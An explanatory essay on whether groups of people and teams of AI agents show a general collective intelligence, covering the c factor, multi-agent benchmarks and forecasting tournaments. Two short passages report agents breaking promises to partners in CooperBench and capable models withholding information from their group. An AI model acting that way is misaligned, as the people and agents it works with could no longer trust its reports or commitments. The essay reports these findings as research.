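The two studies found almost the same result for social sensitivity, and the second fell short of significance only because there were so few groups. It is less certain what the eyes test measures. Bates and Gupta found that it partly reflects IQ, and *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* adds that many people score near the maximum, so it is hard to tell them apart.

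The results on turn-taking do conflict. The confidence interval around the 0.19 runs from about −0.19 to 0.52, which excludes the original figure. Bates and Gupta also found a negative result, so it is doubtful that even turn-taking makes a group smarter.

### Learning and changes of membership

By this evidence, some groups are more versatile than others, at least on the researchers' own battery of tasks. The tests provide much less evidence about whether a group can learn. A group usually attempts each task once, so the score doesn't distinguish a group that starts well and stays at the same level from one that starts badly and improves quickly. The criterion tasks are new to the group, but they too mostly measure performance at one point in time. One sample of 59 groups in *g versus c* included a measure of team learning, which is closer to a test of whether groups can learn.

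In a direct test, researchers would give groups an unfamiliar kind of task, let them practise it over several sessions, and check whether c predicted how fast they improved. They would also need to record what each member learned, because a group can improve when one person works out the task, when everyone does, or when the members find a better way to divide the work. Only the last is clearly learning by the group.

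The batteries also don't test what happens when a group's members change. Woolley and colleagues described c as "a stable property of groups", but each group in their 2010 experiments kept the same members throughout, and in the first study the criterion task came at the end of the same session. A work team may keep its name, habits and written procedures while most of its members leave. If its c score fell to that of a new group whenever two people left, the ability would belong to a particular set of people and not to the team as an organisation.

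Researchers could test this by replacing one member at a time and repeating the battery with new questions. They could also repeatedly reshuffle the same people into different groups. If groups that included certain people kept scoring high, those people's intelligence, effort or skill at working with others would explain most of c. If scores depended mainly on who was working with whom, c would be a property of the combination. Kommol and colleagues found that their model fits best in established groups, which suggests that shared experience matters, but it doesn't show how much of that experience a group can lose and still keep its ability.

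## Do teams of AI agents have a general ability?

Groups of AI agents are much easier to study than groups of people because a researcher can build hundreds of groups from a few models, swap one member at a time, and repeat every task as often as needed. One such study found a general factor that looks stronger than the c factor in human groups. But in other experiments, teams often did worse than a single agent, and their results depended heavily on the task and how the agents communicated.

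### A general factor in groups of models

In a different study from ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues (July 2026) built 108 groups from eight language models and gave the groups five tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, about twice the average in human groups. A first factor accounted for 66.3 per cent of the variance, which is close to the minimum. With five tasks and that average correlation, the first component must account for at least 64 per cent.

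The factor also predicted the groups' results on each task when it was calculated without that task. This check is useful, but it mostly reuses the same correlations. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.55, a plain sum of any four scores would correlate at 0.68 with the fifth. Predicting results on a task from outside the battery would be a harder test.

A group's *skill congruence*, or how well each member's share of the work matches its skills, mattered more than the members' ability. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent on programming and 40 per cent on writing, while another does the reverse. Their average ability is 60 per cent however they divide the work, but the pair scores 80 per cent if each does what it is good at and 40 per cent if they swap. A group that usually divides work well would do better on many tasks, which could produce a general factor even among groups with equally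 able members.

As in the human studies, though, skill congruence may have an unfair advantage as a predictor if researchers calculate it from what the members did during the tasks. It is also hard to interpret for groups of identical models, which all have the same skills, so every division of the work suits them equally well. A researcher could count such a group as perfectly congruent or as having no congruence to measure, and the choice could change how well congruence predicts success.

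A bigger problem is that the groups share members. With only eight models, each one must appear in many of the 108 groups, and groups that share a member will tend to have similar strengths. So for conclusions about AI models in general, the sample size is closer to eight than to 108. Any general factor among the groups may also come from the one found in single models, since a model that is good at most things will raise the scores of every group it joins. Comparing each group's scores with what its members score on their own would help to separate a general ability of groups from that of their members.

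The factor may not be very general either. Games and writing had a correlation of only 0.09, so a group's skill at one was almost no guide to its skill at the other. The correlations for the other nine pairs of tasks must average about 0.60. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In its simulations of groups of simple artificial agents on 30 mathematical tasks, the kind of group that did best depended on the task. Zhou and colleagues also used older models, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for the leading models of late 2026.

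### When a team beats a single agent

A general factor shows how teams compare with one another, but not whether a team is better than one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested this in a controlled experiment for Nature Machine Intelligence. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team:

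- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a leader but also lets the other agents talk to one another.

This gave 260 configurations, each with one model and one arrangement on one benchmark. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, so each agent in a team had less computing budget for reasoning than an agent working alone. The table shows average success rates from the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

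| Type of task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% |

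Teams of agents nearly doubled the score in finance but did badly at planning. The relative change in score averaged −0.3 per cent across all the benchmarks and kinds of team. No kind of team was best on every benchmark, which is a further reason to doubt that one way of organising agents makes them good at everything.

The records of individual attempts suggest why finance and planning differ. In finance, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a leader combined their findings. The planning tasks involved making objects in Minecraft, which a single agent could often do in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.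 The extra messages used computing power that the agents needed for the task.

The single agent's success rate was the best guide to whether a team would help. Above about 45 per cent, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. A stronger model leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the team can still spoil tasks the model would have completed alone. Suppose a team fixes a quarter of the tasks a single agent would fail and spoils a quarter of those it would complete. If the single agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the team gains 17.5 percentage points and loses 7.5, for a net gain of 10. If the single agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the team gains 7.5 points and loses 17.5, for a net loss of 10.

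The 45 per cent rule predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, covering the software and command-line tests. But each configuration had only 20 tasks, so a typical score could be off by about 20 points in either direction. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the statistical link between a single agent's success and the value of extra agents becomes too weak to rely on once the analysis allows for the similarity of results on the same benchmark. Most of the contrast comes from finance and planning, which differ in structure as well as in how well a single agent does. Kim and colleagues themselves call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

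The fixed budget also limits what the results show. It is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but people often use several agents to use more computing on a problem or finish it sooner. A team could be worth having for those reasons even if it does no better with the same budget.

### One right answer or an average

The psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed in 1972 that a group's performance depends on how a task combines its members' contributions. On a *disjunctive* task, one correct member is enough if the others recognise the answer. On a *compensatory* task, the group averages its members' estimates, so some of their errors cancel. Steiner's other types include *additive* tasks, where contributions add up, and *conjunctive* tasks, where the weakest member limits the group's performance. If three agents each handle one step of a plan, and each has a 90 per cent chance of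 getting it right, they will complete the plan only about 73 per cent of the time.

Additional agents could help enormously on disjunctive tasks if their errors were independent. If each agent is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* agents is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The table gives this chance for agents that are each right 40 per cent of the time. The last column shows how often a majority would be right if the agents voted between two possible answers.

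| Agents | At least one is right | A majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |

The same 11 agents are therefore almost certain to produce at least one right answer, but they are quite likely to vote for the wrong one. A team can get close to the figures in the middle column if it can reliably check answers, such as by running a program's tests. Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers, because the right one can then win with 40 per cent of the votes.

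Real agents are not independent, especially if they are copies of one model. In the extreme case, a model always gets the same 40 per cent of questions right and the other 60 per cent wrong. Each copy is still right 40 per cent of the time, but a thousand copies do no better than one. A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of agents,

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' errors. With a correlation of 0.8, five agents are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 1.25.

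Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested these ideas in September with 13 fairly small open models and teams of up to 30 agents. On the five disjunctive benchmarks, five copies of a model did only as well as 1.06 to 1.40 independent agents. On school maths problems, a single agent was right 34 per cent of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54 per cent of problems. Thirty independent agents would have reached almost 100 per cent. Larger teams barely improved the results of voting, because voting selects the model's most common answer, which is often wrong.

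Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own helped much more. With five agents, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 34 to 62 per cent. But the gain was the same with one partner as with 29, so it probably came mostly from the chance to reconsider. The prompt had required an answer before any reasoning, and a single agent with five times the usual text allowance also improved by 12 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, which would have shown how much the partners contributed.

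Averaging the agents' answers reduced error only slightly on the compensatory task, which asked for rough estimates of unknown quantities. About 87 per cent of the squared error came from biases that all copies of a model shared, which averaging can't remove. If a single agent's squared error is 100, averaging five agents reduces it to about 90, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to about 87.

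When a team combined different models, its members' errors were less similar. On the estimates, a mixed team of five small models did better than its best member. On the disjunctive tasks, the best mixed team scored 83 per cent, well above its average member's score but below its strongest member's 87 per cent. A simple vote gives weaker models as much influence as the strongest, so the team can lose the advantage of having a strong member.

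These figures probably understate how much voting could help current models. Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering, regardless of the prompt. They gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting in teams of 30, while the others gained at most one point.

Tasks that reward a variety of ideas suit teams better, because a group gains something from each different idea even if its members never settle on one answer. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* compared 4,541 ideas from teams of language models with 341 from human teams on six problems. The AI teams' ideas were more creative by 1.5 standard deviations. This advantage came from novelty, as the ideas were about as useful as those of the human teams. The AI teams also beat single agents.

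### Tests that require working together

In many of these experiments, each agent could have attempted the whole task alone. Other tests make the agents depend on one another by giving them different information or requiring their work to fit together.

The loosest form of cooperation is an online community. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted questions on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The discussions produced correct answers to 0.14 per cent of 2,158 very hard exam questions, while one of the models that agents on the site commonly use got 15.7 per cent right alone. The discussions scored so low mainly because hardly any agents replied. Agents also ignored most posts where they only had to continue a count, or do an easy sum using a few facts from different comments. The few that attempted the sums nearly always got them right.

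The test is good evidence that many capable agents don't automatically form a capable group. It is weaker evidence about what the agents could do as a team, because nobody had asked them to work together or given them a reason to answer an exam question on a social network, which most people would also ignore.

HiddenBench gives a small team a shared decision and splits the information among its members. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted this design from experiments on people. In one task, four agents choose among a hill, a town at the end of a tunnel and a city across a bridge. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, so the hill looks like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream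 is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but no agent knows that the others have different information.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams with the facts divided among their agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. Human groups also did worse with divided information in a smaller version of the test. The agents could generally reason well enough once they had the facts. When the researchers made every agent reveal everything it knew at the start, GPT-4.1 teams got 93 per cent right on a sample of the tasks. Without this requirement, the agents tended to agree early on the option that the shared facts favoured.

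A less drastic change also worked. The researchers told each agent to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then weigh the evidence before voting. On the same sample, this raised the GPT-4.1 teams' score from 4 to 80 per cent, although the instructions didn't mention that the agents had different information. If a few sentences of instruction can change a team's score this much, a test of a team measures its procedure as well as its members. A general factor found under one set of instructions might look quite different under another.

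Agents' individual ability seems to be an unreliable guide to how well they pool information as a team. On HiddenBench, neither larger models nor better individual reasoning consistently produced better teams. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found something similar when agents were told to maximise their group's revenue and could help one another for free. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Some capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

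*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports that markets of AI agents pooled scattered information better when the agents were more intelligent on average. The improvement was in the markets that did worst, with no significant effect on the typical one. Traders in a market can also all see its price, which may give them some of the information that HiddenBench agents have to get by asking questions.

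*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two AI agents can program together. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents must add different features to the same software. The features are compatible, but they often require changes to the same lines of code. In one task, an agent has to make images editable while its partner adds a backup function to the same process. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. They succeed only if their changes can be merged and both features work.

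Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents often left direct questions unanswered, broke promises about what they would change, or misjudged what their partner was doing. The success rate doesn't show whether a pair would have finished sooner than a single agent. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may cooperate better.

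A team can fail even though its members coordinate, or succeed because one member does all the work. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) therefore measures coordination separately from success. Riedl, who also worked on the c factor in human groups, used a game in which each agent picks a number and the group's total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's choices, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. They do better if some make large adjustments while others hold steady.

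The measure is based on *synergy*, which is information that several agents' choices provide together but not separately. For example, you need to see both of two coin tosses to know whether they match. Riedl calculates how well the current choices of three agents predict the group's next error, and subtracts how well the best pair among them predicts it. A positive result means that all three agents' choices contribute to the prediction. He then shuffles the data to check whether the pattern depends on particular agents having settled into particular roles.

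Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with three kinds of prompt. With a plain prompt, the agents showed some synergy but little coordination towards the goal. Giving each agent a personality made them behave more differently from one another. The agents both took on stable roles and complemented one another in working towards the goal only when Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do.

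However, the success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The measure can therefore show that a group has become organised, but in this experiment better organisation did not clearly improve success. Group size had a clearer effect. In a preliminary experiment with groups of three to 15, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so the odds were more than 60 per cent lower for the largest groups than for the smallest.

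## How do tests of a single machine and tests of a group compare?

Researchers who test groups usually check whether a team that is good at one kind of work is also good at others, while ARC Prize checks whether a machine can master something new to it. Both call what they measure general intelligence, but they choose their tasks differently and compare scores with different things. The table compares the ARC-AGI tests with the test batteries that Woolley and colleagues introduced for human groups, and with the study of 108 groups of language models in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

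| | ARC-AGI tests | Human group batteries | AI group battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | A model with its harness | People working together | A fixed arrangement of models |
| Tasks | Many puzzles or games in one format, each with its own rules | A few tasks that require different ways of working together | Five popular benchmarks of moderate difficulty |
| Novelty | New rules in a format that developers now know | New questions, mostly of familiar kinds | Public questions that models may have trained on |
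| Learning | ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs | Groups usually try each task once | No practice between questions |
| Comparison | People | Other groups | Other groups in the study |
| Prediction of other results | Weak, since some models did well at the puzzles and badly at the games | Average correlation of 0.26 with criterion tasks, according to *g versus c* | Correlations from about 0.5 to over 0.8 with a task left out of the battery |

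A group's score can depend on which other groups are tested. Zhou and colleagues put their scores on a scale like that of IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 across the 108 groups. Adding stronger groups to the study would lower the score of a group at 120, even if its work stayed the same. The score also doesn't show how the group compares with people.

### Consistency and learning

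Group batteries are closer to tests of versatility than the ARC-AGI tests, which are closer to tests of learning. But even a strong c factor shows only that the same groups tend to rank high on several familiar kinds of task, not that any one group is equally good at everything. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, a group's c score correlated at 0.86 with its result on pattern puzzles and 0.80 with its typing, but only 0.42 with moral reasoning and 0.38 with brainstorming, so a group could get a high c score and still be poor at brainstorming.

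The ARC-AGI tests have the opposite gap. A system that learns every ARC-AGI-3 game quickly has shown that it can discover rules by experiment, but it has not had to negotiate, produce original ideas or coordinate with a partner.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by letting groups practise several unfamiliar kinds of task, such as a strange game, an invented language and a negotiation with odd rules. A factor analysis of how fast the groups improve would show whether those that learn one task quickly also learn the others quickly, which neither kind of test shows now. The same design would work for single machines.

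### What the share of variance adds

The number of tasks and their average correlation set a minimum for the first component's share of the variance. This table gives the minimum for different batteries.

| Average correlation | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.28 (human groups) | 42% | 35% | 29% |
| 0.55 (AI groups) | 64% | 60% | 56% |

The shares reported for five tasks, 43 and 66.3 per cent, are barely above these minimums. Woolley and colleagues note that 43 per cent is in the middle of the 30 to 50 per cent range typical of individual intelligence tests. That comparison favours the groups if the individual tests have more parts, because with ten tasks and the same average correlation, the groups' share could have been as low as 35 per cent.

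However, the formula doesn't affect the evidence for a general factor, which is that the tasks correlate positively and that scores on some tasks help to predict results on others.

It also doesn't remove the difference between human and AI groups. Both reported figures are for components, since the correlations that Zhou and colleagues published give a first component that accounts for 66.4 per cent of the variance. A single common factor fitted to the same correlations accounts for about 61 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in Woolley and colleagues' first study. But this is the same difference as between 0.55 and 0.28, so it shouldn't count as a second finding.

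Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers assembled the groups. Woolley and colleagues assigned people at random, so strong and weak members partly balanced each other. The average ability of three randomly chosen people varies only 58 per cent as much as individual ability. But 32 of the 108 AI groups contained only copies of one model, so they had no such balancing. Those groups scored from 53 to 121, while the mixed groups scored from 87 to 118. A wider range of ability tends to produce higher correlations, so an experiment that mixed the models at random might have found a weaker factor.

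The 108 AI groups include only 54 different arrangements of models. Each arrangement was run once with two rounds of answers and once with three, and the two versions usually scored about the same.

### When an individual is really a panel

The human score of 100 per cent on the ARC-AGI tests is the combined score of a panel, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. A group of models would also score 100 per cent if a developer kept only the tasks that at least two of them had solved. A panel scored this way has an advantage over a real team because it doesn't have to decide which member is right.

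A model that samples many answers also resembles a panel. A Qwen model solved 90 per cent of a set of competition maths problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, which corresponds to the human panel's 100 per cent. It solved 16 per cent on a typical attempt, which corresponds to an average individual's score.

Some AI groups could equally well count as individuals. Five copies of Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the eight models, scored highest among the 108 groups, but their process is hard to distinguish from one model writing several drafts. The copies answered separately, read one another's answers and revised their own. The software then took a majority vote or chose the answer most similar to the others.

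Which comparison is fair depends on what someone wants to know:

| Question | Human result | Machine result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task possible for people or machines at all? | At least one success in a panel | At least one success in as many attempts |
| Is the system better than a typical person? | Average score of individuals | Average score of single runs |
| Which should an employer use? | The work a person or team hands in | The work the system hands in, with its full cost |

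A system may reasonably write many drafts in private, since a person can also try out several ideas before answering, as long as it chooses its own final answer and gets no more official attempts than the person. Its ARC-AGI-2 score should then be compared with the individual human average of 66 per cent, which the best models have passed. To compare a model with the panel's 100 per cent, testers should give it as many attempts as the panel had. Ideally these would come from different models, because copies of one model repeat one another's mistakes more than different people are likely to.

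### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares groups of people with groups of AI systems. In its summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best forecasting bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

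According to Metaculus's report on the spring round, the questions came from 17 categories, including elections, health, law and space. One typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions could not get a bot into the team.

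The members of each panel did not have to agree. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus used the median of their forecasts. The tournament therefore compares two panels whose answers were combined by a fixed rule, and provides no evidence about how well people or bots work together.

A statistical tie also doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Metaculus made this point about the spring result, which was based on 99 questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots. The professionals had the better forecast on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

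The teams were about level, but individual rankings favoured the professionals more clearly. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Combining bots helped only up to a point. In the spring, the top bot alone was 4.51 points behind the professional team, and teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. Much larger teams, which included many weaker forecasters, did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind.

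A single bot may itself combine forecasts from several runs or models. According to its maker, the spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research processes at once and combines the forecasts from repeated runs. The highest-placed open-source bot combines forecasts from several language models, using the median by default.

The tournament tests one kind of novelty well, because nobody can memorise the outcome of an event that has not happened. It also covers a wide range of subjects. But every question requires a forecast, so the result is better evidence of broad knowledge and judgement than of the ability to do or learn different kinds of work.

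### One definition for people, machines and groups

*AI Evaluation* describes universal psychometrics, a field that aims to measure people, animals, machines and groups of these on the same terms. In 2014 it was still an open question how to adapt its tests to groups of agents. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) had proposed one framework, which examines how well artificial agents choose problems and divide varied tasks among themselves.

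Andy E. Williams of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi has proposed a much broader theory. Williams's *A Model for General Collective Intelligence* describes a hypothetical platform that would combine a group of people into one reasoning system able to address any problem. *General Collective Intelligence vs the Innate Collective Intelligence Factor*, also by Williams, defines general problem-solving ability in the same way for individuals and groups. It treats concepts as points in a space and problem-solving as finding a path between them. Ability is the volume of this space that a person or group can navigate in a given time. Reasoning counts as collective if it serves the well-being of the group as a whole.

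Williams argues that the platform could increase a group's ability exponentially, because it could search through all the chains in which members pass information and reasoning to one another. The number of chains grows very fast with group size, and ten people can already line up in about 3.6 million orders. But the extra chains will lead to more solved problems only if the platform can find the good ones efficiently. Williams says nobody has built the platform and the prediction needs experimental confirmation. The definition also lacks a practical way to measure a volume of concepts, so testers can't yet use it to score a person or a team.

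Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is easier to extend to groups, since a group can count as an agent if it produces one sequence of actions. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest case, in which the group picks one member at random at the start and that member acts alone throughout. They proved that the group's intelligence is then the average of its members' scores, weighted by each member's chance of being chosen. For example, if one member would score 0.8 in the first of two equally weighted environments and 0.2 in the second, and another would score 0.2 and 0.8, a group that picks between them with equal probability scores 0.5 in each. A group that always used the higher-scoring member for each environment would score 0.8 in both.

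The draw is a useful baseline because it involves no teamwork and can never beat the best member. Alexander and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, averaging performance over many environments is equivalent to measuring it in a single environment that, roughly, begins by choosing one of the others at random. In principle, then, one sufficiently varied test can be as broad as a long list of tests. These results are mathematical, and the paper does not test actual groups.

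Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) ran such a test in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, using simple programs instead of language models. Each agent moves around a grid and sees only its own cell and the eight around it. It earns points for being near a moving "good" object and loses points for being near an "evil" one. A group's score is the average of its members' scores, so groups and lone agents are on the same scale, from −1 to 1. The table gives results for one kind of agent, alone and in groups of ten, averaged over 1,000 runs.

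| Arrangement | About 100 cells | About 900 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Agents leave signals for their neighbours | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| The agent with the best view picks the target | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Agents pool everything they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |

All three kinds of group beat the lone agent, but the best arrangement depended on the size of the grid. Pooling helped most on the large grid, probably because a lone agent sees only nine cells at a time, while ten agents can see up to 90. Chmait and colleagues do not assume that their test measures general intelligence, and it covers only one kind of search task. The results also depend on averaging the members' scores. If one member stayed with the good object while nine wandered elsewhere, the group would score about 0.1, but it would score close to 1 if only its best member counted.
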